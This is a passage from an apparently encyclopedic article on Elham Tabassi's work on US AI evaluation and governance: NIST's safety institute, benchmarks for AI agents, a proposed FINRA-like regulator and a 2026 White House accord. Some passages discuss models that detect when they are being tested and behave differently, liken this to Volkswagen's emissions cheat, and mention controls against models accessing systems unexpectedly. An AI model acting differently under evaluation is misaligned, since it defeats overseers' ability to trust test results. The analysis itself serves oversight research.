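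Members of the House science committee raised a different concern in a letter of December 2023. They said they had learned that NIST meant to award research money through the institute, and suggested that it was not being open about this. Tabassi told AP that NIST was exploring "a competitive process", but she could not yet say how it would choose the recipients. She also said NIST would remain the final author of whatever it produced, which addresses the fear that grant recipients or companies might write the rules.

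The institute also depended on companies' consent for access to their models. The order's reporting duty gave the government a right to some information, but that right ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI policy database AGORA now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The main argument for voluntary access is that it has produced results. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that the institute's successor said its work with OpenAI and Anthropic had found vulnerabilities that the companies then fixed. Those companies had agreed to be tested, so their cases are little evidence of what would happen if a company refused testing or disliked the results.

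### From AISI to CAISSI

In June 2025, after Tabassi had left, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". The centre continued testing models, and on 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release. Carvao reported that it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that reviews before release could slow innovation to "the speed of Washington". Carvao defended narrow, fast testing by experts, but wanted Congress to set limits on it and protect it from political interference.

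In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that encouraged developers of advanced models to give the government 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). NIST and several other bodies had 60 days to decide which models were powerful enough to qualify, CIO Dive reported. Companies could still refuse to give access.

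The centre's director was hired and fired within days in April 2026, and the replacement resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The head of NIST was also the centre's acting director. The centre received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

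By the autumn the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

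Some people argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, while critics feared that officials might alter or play down its findings to please the industry. ABC News reported no example of this, but outsiders cannot check because the centre does not publish its reports. Tabassi had told AP in 2024 that openness and transparency were "a hallmark" of NIST's work, and she also cited them in response to doubts about industry's role in it.

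## Evaluating AI agents and designing an oversight body at Brookings, 2025 and 2026

Tabassi started at Brookings on 10 March 2025. When Brookings (2025) announced the appointment, she said she wanted to combine her technical expertise with "strategic foresight" and to help craft frameworks for governing AI. Brookings cannot issue government guidance, so she has worked mainly by bringing experts together and publishing proposals. Two of her projects continue her work at NIST. One is about how to test AI agents, and the other is about who should test the most powerful models.

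### Why agents are hard to test

Agentic AI systems plan and use tools to act over many steps, with limited human direction. On 14 October 2025, Brookings, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley held a workshop on evaluating them, with more than 40 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) published a brief on the workshop the following April, *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* It summarises the discussion and reports no experiment, so its conclusions are expert opinion.

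The brief found no agreed definition of an AI agent and advised against spending much effort on one. It favored describing systems by their degree of autonomy, learning capacity and goal-directedness, because a definition based on today's products would soon be out of date.

Tabassi explained the testing problem on 15 April 2026 at an event on Stanford's AI Index, an annual report of data about AI whose steering committee she sits on. According to the transcript, Brookings' *Closing the Data Gap for AI Policy* (2026), a tester can mark a language model's single answer and run the question again, but has to judge an agent's whole sequence of decisions. The agent's actions also change its surroundings, so two runs from the same starting point can end differently. When several agents work together, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and finding the source may require the full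 history of their exchanges.

Tabassi called reproducibility for agents "structurally very hard or almost impossible". That is true of a single run, but testers can often reproduce the share of runs that succeed if they can reset the environment each time. They can do this with a simulated office, but not with a live website or a real customer.

### What a score of 90% leaves out

Tabassi and her co-authors argue that a single accuracy score does not show how much an agent's results vary between runs. Suppose an agent that books business trips succeeds in 90% of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that it completes ten in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To complete ten in a row 90% of the time, it would have to succeed in about 99% of runs.

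The same score can also describe very different agents. An erratic agent might have a 90% chance of completing any task on each try, while a predictable agent always completes the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth. Both score 90%. If an employer picks one task at random and assigns it ten times, the erratic agent has a 35% chance of completing all ten runs and the predictable agent has a 90% chance. The employer can also learn which tasks the predictable agent fails and give those to a person.

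NIST researchers have measured this kind of difference in language models. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. Tabassi had left NIST by then and is not an author. A group of the models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the models' results on any one table question were more consistent from run to run, while the logic questions differed less from one another. The table results were therefore closer to those of the predictable agent.

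Keller and colleagues also distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on all similar questions. Evaluators often confuse the two. A hypothetical model that always gives the same answers and gets 160 of 200 questions right has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 80%, with no margin of error. The standard error of its generalised accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 74% to 86%. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without good evidence that they would differ on new questions.

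To narrow such intervals, the team used a statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In the simplest version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the ability minus the difficulty. An AI model with ability 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance for one of difficulty 2. The method needs more assumptions than plain averaging, though evaluators can check some of them. It also showed that the question writers' difficulty ratings poorly predicted which questions the 22 models got wrong.

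This helps with only part of the problem the workshop discussed. Generalised accuracy covers questions like those in the benchmark, so a small margin of error is no evidence that those questions resemble real work.

### Other distortions and the proposed remedies

Tabassi and colleagues list several other ways benchmarks mislead. Test questions can get into the training data, so a model scores well from memory. Developers may also tune their systems to a popular benchmark without improving them for users.

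An accuracy score can also hide an agent's cost. In a hypothetical comparison, if one agent completes 80% of tasks at $1 per attempt and another completes 84% at $10 per attempt, the second ranks higher on accuracy, but each success costs about $12 instead of $1.25. Developers can often raise scores by letting a model read and write more text for each task, which costs more.

Most benchmarks cover tasks that take minutes or hours, but the brief predicts that agents will work for a week at a time within a few years. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time. Real steps are not independent, because an early error changes what the agent does later, so results on short tasks don't reliably predict performance on long ones.

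Tabassi and her co-authors want evaluators to borrow from measurement science, and from fields such as psychology and medicine that have long had to measure things nobody can observe directly. Evaluators would check each test's validity, including whether it covers every part of the concept it is meant to measure. The authors also propose:

- test environments that differ meaningfully from anything in the training data;
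- trials with real users, followed by monitoring after release;
- tests for fields such as health care and finance, designed with experts in those fields;
- logs of what an agent did, what alternatives it considered and why.

These remedies fit the problems, but the authors do not rank them or estimate their costs. They concede that good evaluation is expensive and that grants alone are unlikely to sustain independent evaluators. They also warn that simulated users, though cheap, are poor proxies for real ones. The brief is a research agenda, and a company could not use it as a test procedure. On its *Agentic AI Evaluation* project page, Brookings listed standard benchmarks, open-source tools and test environments among the intended results of further workshops in 2026. In August that year, NIST announced its own framework for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems, including agents.

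### The proposal for a FINRA for AI

By mid-2026 the US government was intervening in the release of particular models. In June, export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models, and OpenAI significantly changed one of its own at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the moves excessive, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in Claims Journal.

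On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body as an alternative in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees US brokerage firms. The firms fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it.

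Under Hassabis's plan, leading AI companies would fund the body, and its board would include independent technical experts. It would decide which models count as "frontier" and test them for dangerous capabilities. At first, companies would volunteer their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were "shown to be effective and robust", as SiliconANGLE quotes him, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the start, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

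Tabassi responded on 23 July with Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Kat Duffy, a technology policy specialist. Both work at the Council on Foreign Relations, which published their article. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that a body like FINRA could be reasonable, but raise five unresolved questions:

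- Independence: companies would be paying for their own evaluation. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and public trust in the ratings suffered.
- National security: the body would discover dangerous capabilities, and its access to every leading company's unreleased models would make it a target for spies. Intelligence agencies might absorb it, but if it kept too far from them, serious dangers could go unexamined.
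- Legitimacy: allies may not accept an American body paid for by industry. The public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
- Access and talent: companies now decide, release by release, what evaluators may see, and most people who can test these models well work in the private sector.
- Measurement: there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and a certificate goes out of date when the model changes.

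FINRA's record supports the worry about independence. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that in its first year with the power to label risky brokerage firms "restricted", FINRA labelled none, while a consultancy found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. FINRA has more public governors than industry ones, which suggests that a public majority on the board is not enough to ensure independence.

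### Separating the money

To protect independence, Nguyen and colleagues would split the work into three functions with separate structures and finances.

| Function | What it involves | Who would pay | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications | Defining "safe" and "tested" | Only funders outside the AI industry | Not named |
| Infrastructure | Building shared testing tools | AI companies | An engineering body such as MLCommons |
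| Evaluation | Testing the models | Not named | Public-interest institutions, such as RAND working with the Center for Democracy & Technology |

RAND would bring experience of classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, would bring expertise in civil rights. The split improves on Hassabis's plan because no company would pay the people who define what it has to achieve. But it is incomplete, because the authors do not identify the neutral funders for the specifications or say who would pay for evaluation, which may well be the most expensive function and is where credit rating went wrong. Companies that pay for the testing tools could also influence what is easy to measure.

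Under the design, companies would also commit money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. A small group with security clearance would share intelligence about threats to improve the tests, but would not write the tests. From the start, the body would sort its findings into public ratings, confidential reports to the company and classified details.

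Nguyen and colleagues want evaluation to become a profession with stable careers, scholarships in return for service, and rules on conflicts of interest. Companies would lend specialists to help build the tools. Allied governments and public-interest groups would have seats, and funds for assessing effects on privacy and other rights would be protected. Tabassi had made a related argument for international cooperation at the AI Index event. She cited a Brookings report that concluded almost no country could control every part of its AI supply, and suggested that countries manage their dependence on one another, partly through shared standards.

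### Certifying a process

Nguyen and colleagues propose that the body certify processes and continuous monitoring rather than single test results. They also want it to say openly that confidence in its early evaluations is only provisional, and to revise its methods regularly.

If a company's model passes a safety test in March and the company updates it in April, a certificate for the March result describes a model that is no longer in use. A process certificate would require the company to retest after each update, watch for incidents and act on them, and an evaluator could check in June whether it had done so.

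This can partly work while measurement is immature. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and stopped when a result crossed its limit, even if experts still disagree about the best test. But a company could follow a good process with poor tests and still earn the certificate, the same weakness that let two lenders with different limits both follow the AI RMF. In early 2026 NIST was still asking for comments on basic practices for running benchmarks, and wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge" (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*).

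The difficulty would grow if Hassabis's plan became mandatory, because the body would then decide which models companies could deploy in the United States. Provisional confidence is an equally weak basis for blocking a product or declaring it safe. Process certification could support a rule requiring companies to complete agreed tests and set up monitoring before releasing a model, but it could not show that the model was safe enough.

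A March 2026 NIST report found that methods and even common terms for monitoring AI systems in use were also still at an early stage. Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco point to this finding in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, summer 2026).

### The measurement trap

Gasser and his co-authors have a more basic objection to oversight based on tests. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that people who know how they will be assessed start to pursue the measure instead of its purpose. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. An AI model may learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. Gasser and his co-authors argue that better tests are necessary but will also become less effective over time.

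They overstate how quickly models adapt to an evaluation when they write that models learn from it while it is going on. Developers normally keep a model's weights fixed during a test and adapt the model in later training. Evaluators can therefore slow this adaptation by keeping their questions secret, but secrecy helps much less if a model can recognise from the situation that it is being tested.

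Tabassi's proposals address much of the objection. The April brief cites Goodhart's point and recommends unfamiliar test environments, field trials and monitoring. At the AI Index event, she warned that agents behave differently when they know they are being tested. Process certification also resembles an example that Gasser and colleagues praise, US Food and Drug Administration guidance under which companies explain in advance how they will modify an AI-enabled medical device and check each change.

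Gasser and colleagues also want every major set of tests to expire unless somebody shows that it still works, and they want independent reviewers to check the tests. Nguyen and colleagues would have the body revise its own methods, but they set no expiry dates and assign no outsider to find out when a test has failed. Both measures would be fairly easy to add to that proposal. Neither group explains how to get a reliable result from a model that can detect when it is being tested.

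The remedies that Gasser and colleagues propose also depend on measurement, because somebody has to measure harm to discover that a safety test no longer predicts it. Their argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on any fixed test, but a much weaker reason to reject Tabassi's aim of basing governance on measurement.

### The White House accord

Hassabis wanted the new body running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The Trump administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for the leading AI companies, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

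In September the White House reached a looser agreement with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

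| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models, appoint an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to have independent board members meet to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The controls are meant to ensure, among other things, that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", in the White House's words, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

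Like Tabassi's proposal, the accord deals more with controls and monitoring than with single test scores. But it lacks most of the independence she and her co-authors asked for. Each company hires its own auditor, as bond issuers hired the rating agencies, and the minimum standards are internal. Tom Wheeler, also writing for Brookings, objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. The White House has considered making the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Without common standards written outside the companies, a binding framework would require an audit but let each company decide much of what the auditor checks.
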